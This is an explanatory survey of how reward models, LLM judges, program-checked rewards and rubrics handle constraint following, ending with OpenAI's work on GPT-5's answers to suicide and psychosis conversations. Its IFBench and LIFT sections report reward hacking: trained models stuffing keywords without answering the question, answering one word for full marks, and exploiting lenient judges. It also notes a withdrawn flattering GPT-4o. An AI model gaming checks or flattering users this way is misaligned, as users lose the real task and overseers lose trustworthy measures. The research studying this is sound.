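| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

Dedicated reward models do not appear here because they give each answer a single overall score and cannot fill in a checklist. Nobody measured how well people rank whole answers on this benchmark, so the human score of 0.755 is not a fair comparison for Skywork-Reward-V2's 0.133.

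The judges' main error was missing violations. The answers met 74.6% of all constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would get an F1 of about 0.85 for met constraints and 0 for violated ones. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct did little better. If we treat the averages as results from one pooled set, Gemini-3-Pro missed about two in five violations, DeepSeek-V3.2 more than three in five, and the human graders about one in three. All of them wrongly reported violations for only about one in twenty of the constraints that were met.

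This pattern would weaken reinforcement learning. If a judge overlooks the one constraint that separates two answers, it gives both the same score, and the policy learns nothing from the difference. The policy may also learn to ignore constraints that are hard to check, since breaking them brings no penalty.

General models did both tasks, so we can see how much the checklist helped them. GLM-4.6, an open model from Zhipu AI, rose from an average tau of 0.270 on whole answers to 0.422 with checklists, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0.288 to 0.395. But on single messages, where all the constraints are in one place, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse with a checklist (0.359) than without one (0.397), and so did Gemini-3-Flash. On system prompts, the checklist doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's tau from 0.208 to 0.415.

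The checklist helps partly because someone has already decided which constraints apply. The annotators who corrected the checklists removed constraints that a later message had replaced, and in the published examples of conflict, the checklist lists only the system prompt's rules. A developer who wanted the same benefit in training would need a reliable checklist for every prompt.

Extra computation also helped. Turning off GLM-4.6's step-by-step reasoning lowered its checklist tau from 0.422 to 0.284. Taking the majority verdict of seven separate gradings raised it to 0.484, and nine did no better. For Qwen-3-32B, a weaker model, repeated grading raised tau only from 0.285 to 0.298.

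### The hardest constraints

Judges were best at constraints on number and format, such as a 15-line poem or an answer in JSON format. They did worst on constraints of style and situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. A style constraint might require magical realism, while a situation constraint might require the model to answer as Churchill near the end of the Second World War, or as an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease and confused memories. Wen and colleagues suggest that judging such constraints as simply met or missed may work badly, since an answer can partly meet them, for example by sounding somewhat like Churchill.

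Judges also did better when an instruction simply listed its constraints than when it was chained or conditional. A chained instruction sets several tasks in order, each with its own requirements, such as giving the year a painting was made, then its background, then its influence. A conditional instruction might ask for a description in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese if it does not. To grade an answer about the *Mona Lisa*, the judge has to decide whether the painting shows an animal before it can check the language.

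Even a numerical constraint can be hard to check if it governs only part of an answer, as Wen, Niu and colleagues point out in *ScopeIF* (2026). If a user asks for ten titles of eight words each, the judge must find the titles before counting their words. A program counts accurately but may not recognise the titles if the answer formats them unexpectedly. A language model can usually find them but often miscounts.

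Judges ranked answers less accurately as the number of constraints grew, and also in conversations of four or more turns. Answers from stronger models were harder to rank too, probably because they were better and more alike. Meta's human annotators had also found answers harder to rank as Llama 2's chat model improved. Judges therefore need to improve as models do, at least if they have to tell the models' answers apart.

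### RewardBench 2 and single constraints

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) included a simpler version of the task nine months earlier. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, one of which is precise instruction following. For this area, the researchers took 160 prompts that people had written to chatbots and added one constraint to each, such as answering without the letter "u". A judge chooses among four answers, only one of which meets the constraint, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A program checks which answer meets the constraint, and the researchers confirmed by hand that meeting it had not otherwise made the answer worse.

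According to the paper's introduction, leading models score below 40% on this part, but scores have since risen. In the revised paper's results table, Skywork-Reward-V2 ranks first at 66.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61.9%. In 2026 Wen and colleagues measured 79.4% for Gemini-3-Flash and 64.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2.

Smaller or cheaper judges can also improve with written guidance or tools. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, gave judges guidance that a language model had drafted from 100 of the 160 cases. On the remaining 60, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 45.0% to 76.1%. Sixty cases are few, and the guidance came from the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on other kinds of constraint. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports 55.0% for a judge that can use tools, compared with 41.9% for the best other judge in its comparison.

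Skywork-Reward-V2 did far better than chance on RewardBench 2 but only slightly better than chance on IF-RewardBench. The two tasks differ in several ways. In the RewardBench 2 task, each prompt has one added constraint that a program can check, and all three wrong answers break it. In IF-RewardBench, the judge must weigh about five constraints, some of them about tone or role, and the better of two answers may differ from the other on only one. Success with single, checkable constraints is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can handle a realistic list of constraints.

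### How much this says about RLHF

The benchmark does not directly test whether human preference comparisons teach constraints, because the reward models did not learn from human comparisons alone. AI models labelled or filtered most of the data for Skywork-Reward-V2. The 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2's reward model trained on more than 2.4 million human-annotated and AI-generated pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The low scores might come from AI labellers that overlooked violations, from a shortage of prompts with several constraints, or from the use of a single score. Separating these causes would require training reward models on human labels only, with different numbers of heavily constrained prompts.

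The researchers also chose complex instructions on purpose. Only about a quarter of InstructGPT's reward-model prompts had any explicit constraint, apart from those about safety, so the tau here could greatly understate a reward model's average performance in use. This caveat matters less to a developer whose customers write long system prompts, since nearly every conversation will involve several constraints.

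Poor ranking also did less damage than expected when judges only had to pick the best answer. Wen and colleagues collected 300 new prompts from a chat service, had a model write eight answers to each, and let the judges choose the best. Gemini-3-Flash's choices met 85.4% of the constraints and Skywork-Reward-V2's met 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose rankings of whole answers had a tau of zero, still chose answers that met 79.6%, which is probably close to what random choice would achieve. Gemini, the best judge, gained about 6 points over Llama, and Skywork, the reward model, gained about 2. Reinforcement learning might widen these differences, because it applies the judge's preferences many thousands of times, but the researchers did not train a policy to test this.

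Malik and colleagues did train policies, using PPO with 17 different reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but among those with average scores between 49.8 and 68.5, the trained policies performed about equally well. It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy had started from the same model. When they had not, even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. These results are averages over nine tests of general ability, so gains elsewhere could hide a loss in following constraints.

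## IFBench: training on constraints that a program can check

For many constraints, a program can replace the judge model. It can count words, search for a forbidden letter or test whether an answer is valid JSON, and its result can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Computing such a verifiable reward takes almost no compute per answer, and it works even for instructions where no annotator has compared answers. But the policy learns only what the program measures, and a program that counts sentences gives the same reward whether or not they make sense.

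### Rewarding one poem

Suppose a user asks for a poem about winter in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer writes a short program that splits an answer into sentences and returns 1 if they all start with g and 0 otherwise. During training, the policy writes eight poems for this prompt, and two pass.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.25, from each poem's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.43. Each passing poem gets a value of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training makes the two passing poems more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight had failed, their rewards would have been equal and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

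The program gives a beautiful poem a 0 if one sentence breaks the constraint, even if a reward model would score the poem highly. The developer can also attach the same constraint to a request for a recipe or a letter and reuse the program unchanged, so a few lines of code can be enough for thousands of training prompts.

The program can reject a good response or accept a poor one. If it splits the text at every full stop, it will reject "Gales began at 3 p.m. on Monday", although the sentence does start with g. It will also give full marks to a poem that consists only of the word "Go."

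### IFEval and Tülu 3

IFEval, released in 2023, used programs to test whether models follow constraints. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 templates, and a short Python function checks each constraint. This let developers measure how well a model followed constraints without paying graders or relying on a judge model.

In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI used the same kind of check in training. It trained its Tülu 3 models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference comparisons, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which it called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Other developers adopted the name. For the 8-billion-parameter model, preference training still produced most of the improvement on IFEval. DPO raised the score from 72.8% to 81.1%, and RLVR added 1.3 points.

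By 2025 IFEval was so easy that it no longer separated good models from mediocre ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. It argues that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model, for example, describes making training data with constraints from IFEval's list.

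### Fifty-eight unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models could follow constraints they had not been trained on. (A separate benchmark for reward models has the same name.) IFBench has 58 constraints that are not in IFEval. Some are constraints that users said they had tried, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One constraint requires the response to have two statements for every question, and another requires it to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!).

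The researchers added these constraints to 300 unpublished prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. People checked that each constraint suited its prompt, since a rule about code would make no sense in a request for a summary.

Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B fell from 81.1% to 25.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 74.7% to 31.3%. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of the time, also scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting, but they also chose challenging constraints, so some of the drop reflects a harder test.

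### What more varied training recovered

Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 29 more constraints for training, with a program to check each, and combined them with IFEval's 25. None of these constraints appears in IFBench. The researchers attached them to prompts from Tülu 3's training data and used a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts, two or three times as many as OpenAI had for InstructGPT's reward model.

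The table shows results for Tülu 3 8B after its original training and after each of two versions of the new training. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares answers to general requests.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO version, trained on varied constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
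| The same, with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on varied constraints raised the DPO version's IFBench score by 19 points. Accuracy rose most on word-choice constraints, from 7.0% to 48.1%, and least on counting constraints, from 45.3% to 53.1%.

More varied training prompts helped. Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better than models trained on up to three, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the 1 to 20 range. Training on a wider range that included the tested numbers worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

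Training on some kinds of constraint could make up for leaving out others. When the researchers left all constraints on capital letters or on format out of training, the IFEval score barely changed, but leaving out those on length or keywords lowered it much more.

The same programs can also produce preference comparisons. The researchers had five models answer the prompts, then paired an answer that met every constraint with an answer that broke at least one. When training started from Tülu 3's DPO version, more DPO on these pairs gave 79.7% on IFEval, slightly below the starting score, while GRPO on the same prompts gave 89.7%. On IFBench the two methods were much closer, at 29.3% and 30.6%, a difference of about four prompts.

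Comparisons were also scarcest for the hardest prompts, because each pair needed an answer that met every constraint. The best of the five models produced such answers only 26% of the time. Of all the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five, so the pairs contained few examples of how to meet five constraints at once.

Pretrained models that went straight into this training scored even higher on IFBench than models that had first been trained to chat, with a Llama model reaching 54.1% and a Qwen model 53.7%. They also wrote out their reasoning first and had five times as much room for it, so the advantage may have come from the reasoning. The Qwen model did poorly on other tests, solving only 15.3% of a set of school mathematics problems and scoring 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

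### Scores in 2026

Unfamiliar constraints were still difficult for strong models in early 2026. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Precision over Diversity* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.1% on IFEval but 44.6% on IFBench, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.6% and 68.7%.

By November, Grok 4.3 had the highest score, 83.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models. The model still failed about one prompt in six. Open-weight models were close behind. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 82.8% for Qwen 3.8 Max and 79.6% for Beam, an open-weight model from a US developer.

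These scores may overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar constraints. The 58 constraints have been public since July 2025, so developers could have trained on them or on close imitations, as they did with IFEval. IFBench also grades only whether an answer meets the constraint, so an answer can pass without doing the task the user asked for.

### Accurate rewards or varied constraints

People also ask for things that no program can check, such as a sympathetic tone. Some developers therefore train on both kinds of constraint, using programs to check what they can and a judge model to grade the rest. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the judged constraints help.

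The researchers used VerInstruct, a public dataset of 22,000 training items. Programs could check 22.3% of the items, and Qwen3-32B judged the rest. The researchers trained four models on the checkable items alone, on the judged items alone, and on both together. An answer earned a reward of 1 only if it met every constraint. The table gives each model's average over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Checked by program | Graded by judge | Mixture |
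|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Training on checkable items beat training on judged ones for all four models, although there were fewer than a third as many checkable items. According to the paper's abstract, it also consistently beat training on the mixture, but the averages don't support this. Training on checkable items scored higher than the mixture for two models and lower for the other two, never by more than 0.6 points.

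Training on program-checked constraints also improved results on instructions with softer constraints. On CFBench, which includes constraints on style, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44% to 49% after training on program-checked items alone, and to 47% after training on judged items alone. Training on a mixture of the two raised it to 51%, and the mixture matched or beat program-checked training on CFBench for every model.

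A higher CFBench score is weak evidence that the softer skills improved. The benchmark's instructions also contain checkable constraints, and an instruction counts only if the answer meets every constraint in it. A model that got better at counting words could therefore score higher without any improvement in tone. A judge model also grades the answers, so its blind spots affect the results.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the poor results of training with a judge model to the judge. Measured against expert verdicts on 200 test items, Qwen3-32B as a judge caught only 20.9% of the bad answers to instructions with softer constraints, but 54.7% when it graded one constraint at a time. Programs caught 81.2% of the bad answers to checkable instructions. During training, the judge-graded model earned about 4% more reward than the program-checked one but scored about 2% lower on the tests, a sign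 that it had learned to exploit the judge.

They then imitated a lenient judge by having the program give full marks to some answers at random. Scores held up when it did this for up to 10% of answers, but fell as the share grew further. When the program and the judge made errors at the same rate, training with either one gave almost the same IFEval scores, which supports the view that grading accuracy accounted for most of the difference.

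The most successful training mixture in the paper still includes some judged constraints. The researchers removed every prompt that had never earned a reward in a short trial run and allowed at most one judged constraint per prompt. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.8 with this mixture, compared with 57.3 with the original. Removing the unrewarded prompts produced most of the gain, raising the average to 62.7 on its own. Zeng and colleagues accept that variety helps when the rewards are accurate.

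An earlier experiment on the same dataset suggests the opposite. In *VerIF* (2025), which combined programs with a judge model, removing the judge lowered the CFBench score from 72% to 59%, while removing the programs barely changed it, at 73%. Even on IFEval, which contains only checkable constraints, removing the judge lowered the score slightly more than removing the programs did. *VerIF* used QwQ-32B as its judge, which caught 33.1% of bad answers in Zeng and colleagues' test, compared with 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. A better judge may explain part of the disagreement.

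Programs are also less reliable when a constraint governs only part of an answer. For *ScopeIF*, Wen and colleagues had people label whether answers met 5,350 constraints, many of this kind. Programs agreed with the human labels 80% to 86% of the time, depending on which model wrote the code. The same models agreed 82% to 92% of the time when they acted as judges. Agreement was highest, at 88% to 94%, when the judge wrote and ran a small program for each answer and used the result in its verdict.

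### Answers that pass the check and neglect the task

Pyatkin and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes failed to answer the user's question. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The constraints required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four particular keywords and at least five uses of the word "interview". The model kept repeating "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold type and never worked out a price.

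This is reward hacking, and milder forms of it affected the answers more widely. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When GPT-4.1 graded answers to the benchmark prompts with the constraints removed, it gave higher scores to the model's answers from before the training.

The researchers tried adding a reward model. An answer that passed the program's check gained 1 point if it scored above 7, roughly the reward model's average, and lost half a point otherwise. An answer that failed the check gained nothing, whatever the reward model's score. AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6% (last row of the Tülu 3 table), but the model kept only about a quarter of the IFBench gain. The two runs also differed in their training settings, so the reward model may not be the only cause.

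Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tracked the same problem during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues published for training. By step 180, the reward on new prompts had reached its maximum, while the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. Given a prompt for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered only "China" and received full marks.

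Goldstein and colleagues fix this by scoring the content as well, so a one-word answer would earn almost nothing. Each task in their training set asks for a document on some topic, and most tasks supply an outline. A section might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how a championship began. Programs check the first two conditions, and a judge model grades the third. For tasks with an outline, these conditions make up 90% of the reward, and following the outline makes up the rest.

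Answers stayed long throughout this training, with a median between 389 and 534 words. They also stayed long in a version without outlines, which was closer to the older training prompts. The training had a smaller effect on test scores. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, in the table below, are outside benchmarks with a wider range of constraints.

| Benchmark | Before training | Constraints only | LIFT |
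|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT prevented the collapse, but its large gain was on a benchmark made by the same generator as its training tasks. Its largest gain on any other benchmark was 1.1 points, on IFEval. On IFBench it gained 0.8 points, while training on constraints alone gained 16. Some of those 16 points may have come from answers too short to be useful, which IFBench would not penalise.

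Reflection also found, while training Beam, that using only a program to check answers led the model to avoid the underlying task. It therefore rewarded an answer only if it passed the program's check and a judge model agreed that it genuinely addressed the request. In 70% of these prompts, the constraint was in the developer's message rather than the user's, so the model also practised obeying rules the user had not set.

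Reflection reports "gains of 24.7%" on IFBench from all its instruction-following training together, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the second check. Reflection also doesn't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Assuming the training ended near the finished model's 79.6%, the model started at about 55% if the gain is in percentage points and about 64% if it is relative.

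### Rubrics for conditions that no program can check

A rubric lists separate criteria for a good answer, which a judge model can grade one by one. For a reply to a bereaved customer, the criteria might be that the reply offers condolences before mentioning the account, explains which documents to send and does not try to sell anything. Unlike a preference comparison, a graded rubric shows which criteria an answer failed.

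AdvancedIF, which a team led by Yun He introduced in 2025, is both a benchmark and an example of this kind of training. Each of its 1,645 prompts has an expert-written rubric, usually with six to ten criteria. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the team showed that training on rubric rewards also improved results on other instruction-following benchmarks. The team did not release its training data or code, however, and the need for experts to write the rubrics limits how far others can extend the method.

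Beam's developers bought prompts for writing, planning, summarisation and similar work from outside vendors, with longer rubrics averaging about 21.8 criteria per prompt. An answer earned 1 if it met every required criterion and 0 otherwise. Reflection found that this all-or-nothing score produced more answers that were fully correct than averaging the criteria or combining the score with partial credit. It says the AdvancedIF team had reached a consistent result.

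An all-or-nothing reward works only if the policy is already fairly good. If a policy meets each of 22 criteria 95% of the time, independently, about 32% of its answers earn the reward. At 80% per criterion, fewer than 1% do, and a group of eight answers would contain a success only about 6% of the time. In the other groups every answer would fail, so the policy would learn nothing from them. This is also why removing prompts that never earned a reward helped Zeng and colleagues so much.

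Partial credit worked better than all-or-nothing rewards for the small models in *ScopeIF*. Qwen3-4B averaged 47.3 over four benchmarks with an all-or-nothing reward, 50.0 when the reward was the share of constraints met, and 52.8 when near misses also counted. Qwen3-8B averaged 49.4, 53.3 and 55.2 with the same three rewards.

Wen and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. They measured how far an answer was from meeting a constraint, divided that by a typical size for the constraint to get v, and gave the answer a grade of e^(−3v). Suppose an answer meets three of its four constraints but runs to 120 words when the limit is 100. If v is 0.2, the grade is about 0.55 and the total reward is (3 + 0.55) / 4, or 0.89. A 200-word answer would get a total reward of 0.76. Meeting one more constraint always raises the reward more than any improvement in the near misses, so the policy can't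 gain by almost meeting every constraint.

Both findings may be right. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time, so it probably satisfied whole rubrics often enough to learn from them. The *ScopeIF* constraints are also measurable, while it is harder to judge how much is missing from a condolence.

Rubric scores can also be inconsistent because the judge is. *RAR^2* (2026) sorts criteria by whether the judge scores them consistently and whether they separate better answers to a prompt from worse ones. Training that accounted for this reliability beat training with ordinary rubric rewards by an average of 3.1% for one Qwen model and 3.7% for a larger one, on benchmarks that include health questions.

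### What people still have to decide

Verifiable rewards and rubrics reduce the number of answers that people must compare, but someone still has to decide what a good answer requires. The program for the flower shop prompt ran all its checks correctly, but nobody had written one about the price. A condition that nobody thinks to include is missing from the reward, much as a type of prompt that nobody compares is missing from preference data.

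People also have to test the grader, which takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. Goldstein and colleagues had annotators label 305 pairs of a criterion and a piece of text, whereas Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. LIFT's judge detected only 10 of the 78 failures they labeled when given the whole document, and 33 when given just the relevant passage. LIFT gives the judge just the passage, so it still doesn't penalize most failures of content.

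Expert labels are less certain for constraints that a program can't check. The three experts who gave verdicts for Zeng and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.78 on these constraints and 0.91 on checkable ones, where 1 means full agreement. A senior researcher settled the cases where they differed most.

A policy can also learn the weaknesses of the judge that rewards it, so a different grader should measure its progress. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on reward hacking with rubrics, used one model to supply rewards and another to evaluate the results.

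Reflection went back to human preferences for Beam's general helpfulness, which neither programs nor task-specific rubrics covered. Every two weeks it collected new judgements of the latest model's answers to 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair, and used them to recalibrate its judges. In an early version of this training, measured quality had peaked and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Annotators at first cared most about whether an answer covered the whole request, but they gave more weight to focus as the answers improved, so a judge calibrated only on the early answers would have kept rewarding coverage.

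## GPT-5 and conversations about suicide and psychosis: rare prompts with high stakes

Reflection's fortnightly batches of 200 to 300 prompts can track what people want from ordinary answers, but they would seldom include a message from someone thinking about suicide. OpenAI estimates that about one ChatGPT message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking. If Reflection's prompts had the same rate, about one in seven batches of 300 would contain such a message.

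The estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025. The article describes an October 3 update to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, and reports how often these conversations occur and how much targeted work improved the answers.

### How rare the conversations are

OpenAI looked for warning signs of psychosis, mania and emotional reliance. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, and mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean an attachment to ChatGPT that crowds out other people or obligations.

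| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. One person can appear in more than one row.

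A small percentage of users is still many people. Out of every million weekly users, about 1,500 gave explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

If annotators received a random sample of 33,000 ChatGPT messages, about the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, they would see about 17 with signs of suicidal thinking and 3 with signs of psychosis or mania. A developer would have to sample about 2 million messages to collect 1,000 with signs of suicidal thinking, and about 10 million to collect 1,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

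Seventeen messages can't represent the variety of people who might send them. One person states a plan, another hints at it after hours of talk about something else, and a third writes in a language few annotators read. More specific kinds of messages may be missing altogether. If a particular kind of delusion appeared in one in ten messages with signs of psychosis or mania, a sample of 33,000 messages would have about a 72% chance of containing no example of it.

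### Why an average score barely registers a failure

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model on a random sample of messages. The versions are equally good except on messages with signs of suicidal thinking, where the first always gives the better answer. The first version would win 50.025% of the comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the ordinary sampling error is about half a percentage point, or 20 times the 0.025-point gap between that win rate and an even split.

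The more dangerous version of a model can even win on average. In an invented example, a change makes answers a little more agreeable, and people prefer the new version 51% of the time on ordinary messages but never on messages about suicide. Because those messages are rare, the new version still wins 50.97% of comparisons overall. Agreeableness is a real hazard here, and in spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, an earlier default model.

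These differences look small in OpenAI's later measurements. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the new model rewrote the last answer in each of a set of recent conversations, with identifying details removed. An automatic grader then checked the answers against OpenAI's policies. On mental health, 99.9973% complied, compared with 99.9946% for the previous model. The score rose by less than three thousandths of a percentage point, but the estimated number of violations halved, from 54 to 27 per million answers.

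Even 27 violations per million may be a high failure rate among the people concerned. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 100 messages per million. If all the violations occurred in answers to those messages, the model would be failing about a quarter of them. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different models and dates, OpenAI's mental health policy also covers isolated delusions, and the grader makes mistakes. But a model can comply 99.997% of the time and still fail often on the messages that matter, and a developer has to look at those messages separately to find out whether it does.

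### Why detection brings false alarms

A developer can use an automatic detector to pick out the relevant messages instead of drawing messages at random. OpenAI compares using a detector to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If 1,000 out of 10 million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other messages would flag 900 relevant messages and about 10,000 irrelevant ones. Only about one in twelve flagged messages would be relevant. Signs of suicidal thinking are five times as common, so if the same detector looked for those, about 31% of the messages it flagged would be relevant.

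The detector would still cut the number of messages a clinician has to read from 10 million to about 10,900, which would take about 360 hours at two minutes each. Some of the false alarms are also useful for training. A nurse asking about a patient, or a student writing about a novel, may use the same words as a person in danger, and a model needs examples of both to avoid treating every mention of suicide as a crisis.

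The messages that the detector misses are a harder problem, because they are probably not a random tenth of those it should catch. It is more likely to miss people who hint at their intentions than people who state them, so training data gathered this way will contain too few hints. A more sensitive detector would catch more hints but also raise more false alarms.

False alarms also make the prevalence figures uncertain. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would give a prevalence estimate of about 0.01% even if no user had psychosis or mania. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

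### Written descriptions and clinical judgement

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, for each of the three areas. They describe the features of sensitive conversations and which answers are desirable or undesirable. For example, the model should not affirm a belief that has no basis in reality if the belief may be connected to distress, and it should notice indirect signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI used the guides both to teach the model and to evaluate it.

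In one published example, late in a long conversation, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The updated model acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts. It then offers a breathing exercise and suggests contacting a friend or a mental health professional. An annotator without clinical training might reasonably have preferred a sympathetic-sounding answer that went along with the user's belief.

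For clinical judgement, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal answers to mental health prompts, rating the safety of answers from different models, analysing the model's answers, and advising on the general approach. Ordinary annotators do the first two jobs in supervised fine-tuning and preference comparison.

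The company therefore addressed several coverage problems at once by looking for prompts that a random sample would miss, asking people who could judge the answers, and writing down the reasons that a single preference score leaves out. It does not say how many training examples this produced, or how it divided the training between example answers, comparisons and automatic grading. So the results can't show how much the clinicians' judgements contributed, or whether RLHF with the right annotators would have been enough.

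OpenAI also changed the product around the model. ChatGPT began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, offering more crisis hotlines, and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

### How much the answers improved

OpenAI compared the update with the August version of GPT-5 in automated tests and traffic estimates, and with GPT-4o in clinicians' ratings.

| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
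|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant answers on automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

For psychosis and mania, the automated tests suggest by far the largest improvement. In these tests, which used more than 1,000 conversations in each area, non-compliant answers fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%. The clinicians, who reviewed more than 1,800 answers across the three areas, found a drop of about 40%. Part of the gap may come from the different baselines, since GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August version of GPT-5. The automated graders also applied the taxonomies that OpenAI had used in training, so the model may have learned the graders'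 criteria more thoroughly than what clinicians value.

The choice of test conversations also exaggerates the contrast. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each failed on a different 10% of conversations, the first would score 0% and the second 100% on a test made only from the first model's failures. This selection can't account for the whole improvement, because OpenAI also found fewer bad answers in real traffic, which it had not chosen for difficulty.

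Hard cases are still worth testing because a random sample of the same size would contain almost no failures. Testing them shows whether a known weakness has become smaller, but traffic measurements are needed to show how often users encounter it. The estimated fall in failures in suicide and self-harm traffic is partly due to additional safeguards OpenAI introduced around that time, as well as to the model's training.

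OpenAI's announcement also gives percentage reductions in undesirable answers but not the rates themselves. If clinicians had objected to 40% of GPT-4o's answers on psychosis and mania, a 39% reduction would still leave about 24% undesirable.

Long conversations were especially difficult because they give a model more chances to fail. If a model has an independent 99% chance of answering safely at each turn, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer in a hundred turns. OpenAI built a separate set of long conversations that were likely to go wrong and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them.

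The update did little visible harm to performance elsewhere. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. Most of OpenAI's other safety scores rose.

### Experts who disagree, and a company that tests itself

Clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. InstructGPT's annotators, who mostly judged much more ordinary answers, agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If each answer had one correct verdict and clinicians made independent mistakes, 74% agreement would mean that each clinician was right about 85% of the time. But some answers may not have one correct verdict. Two competent psychiatrists can disagree about how firmly to challenge a delusion, and more votes would not settle which of them is right.

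Experts avoid some of the errors that ordinary annotators make, such as rewarding warmth that reinforces a false belief, but they still disagree about what good care requires. They are also expensive, so a developer can't collect many opinions on every answer. A written taxonomy settles these disagreements in advance and makes grading more consistent, but a mistake in the taxonomy affects every grade.

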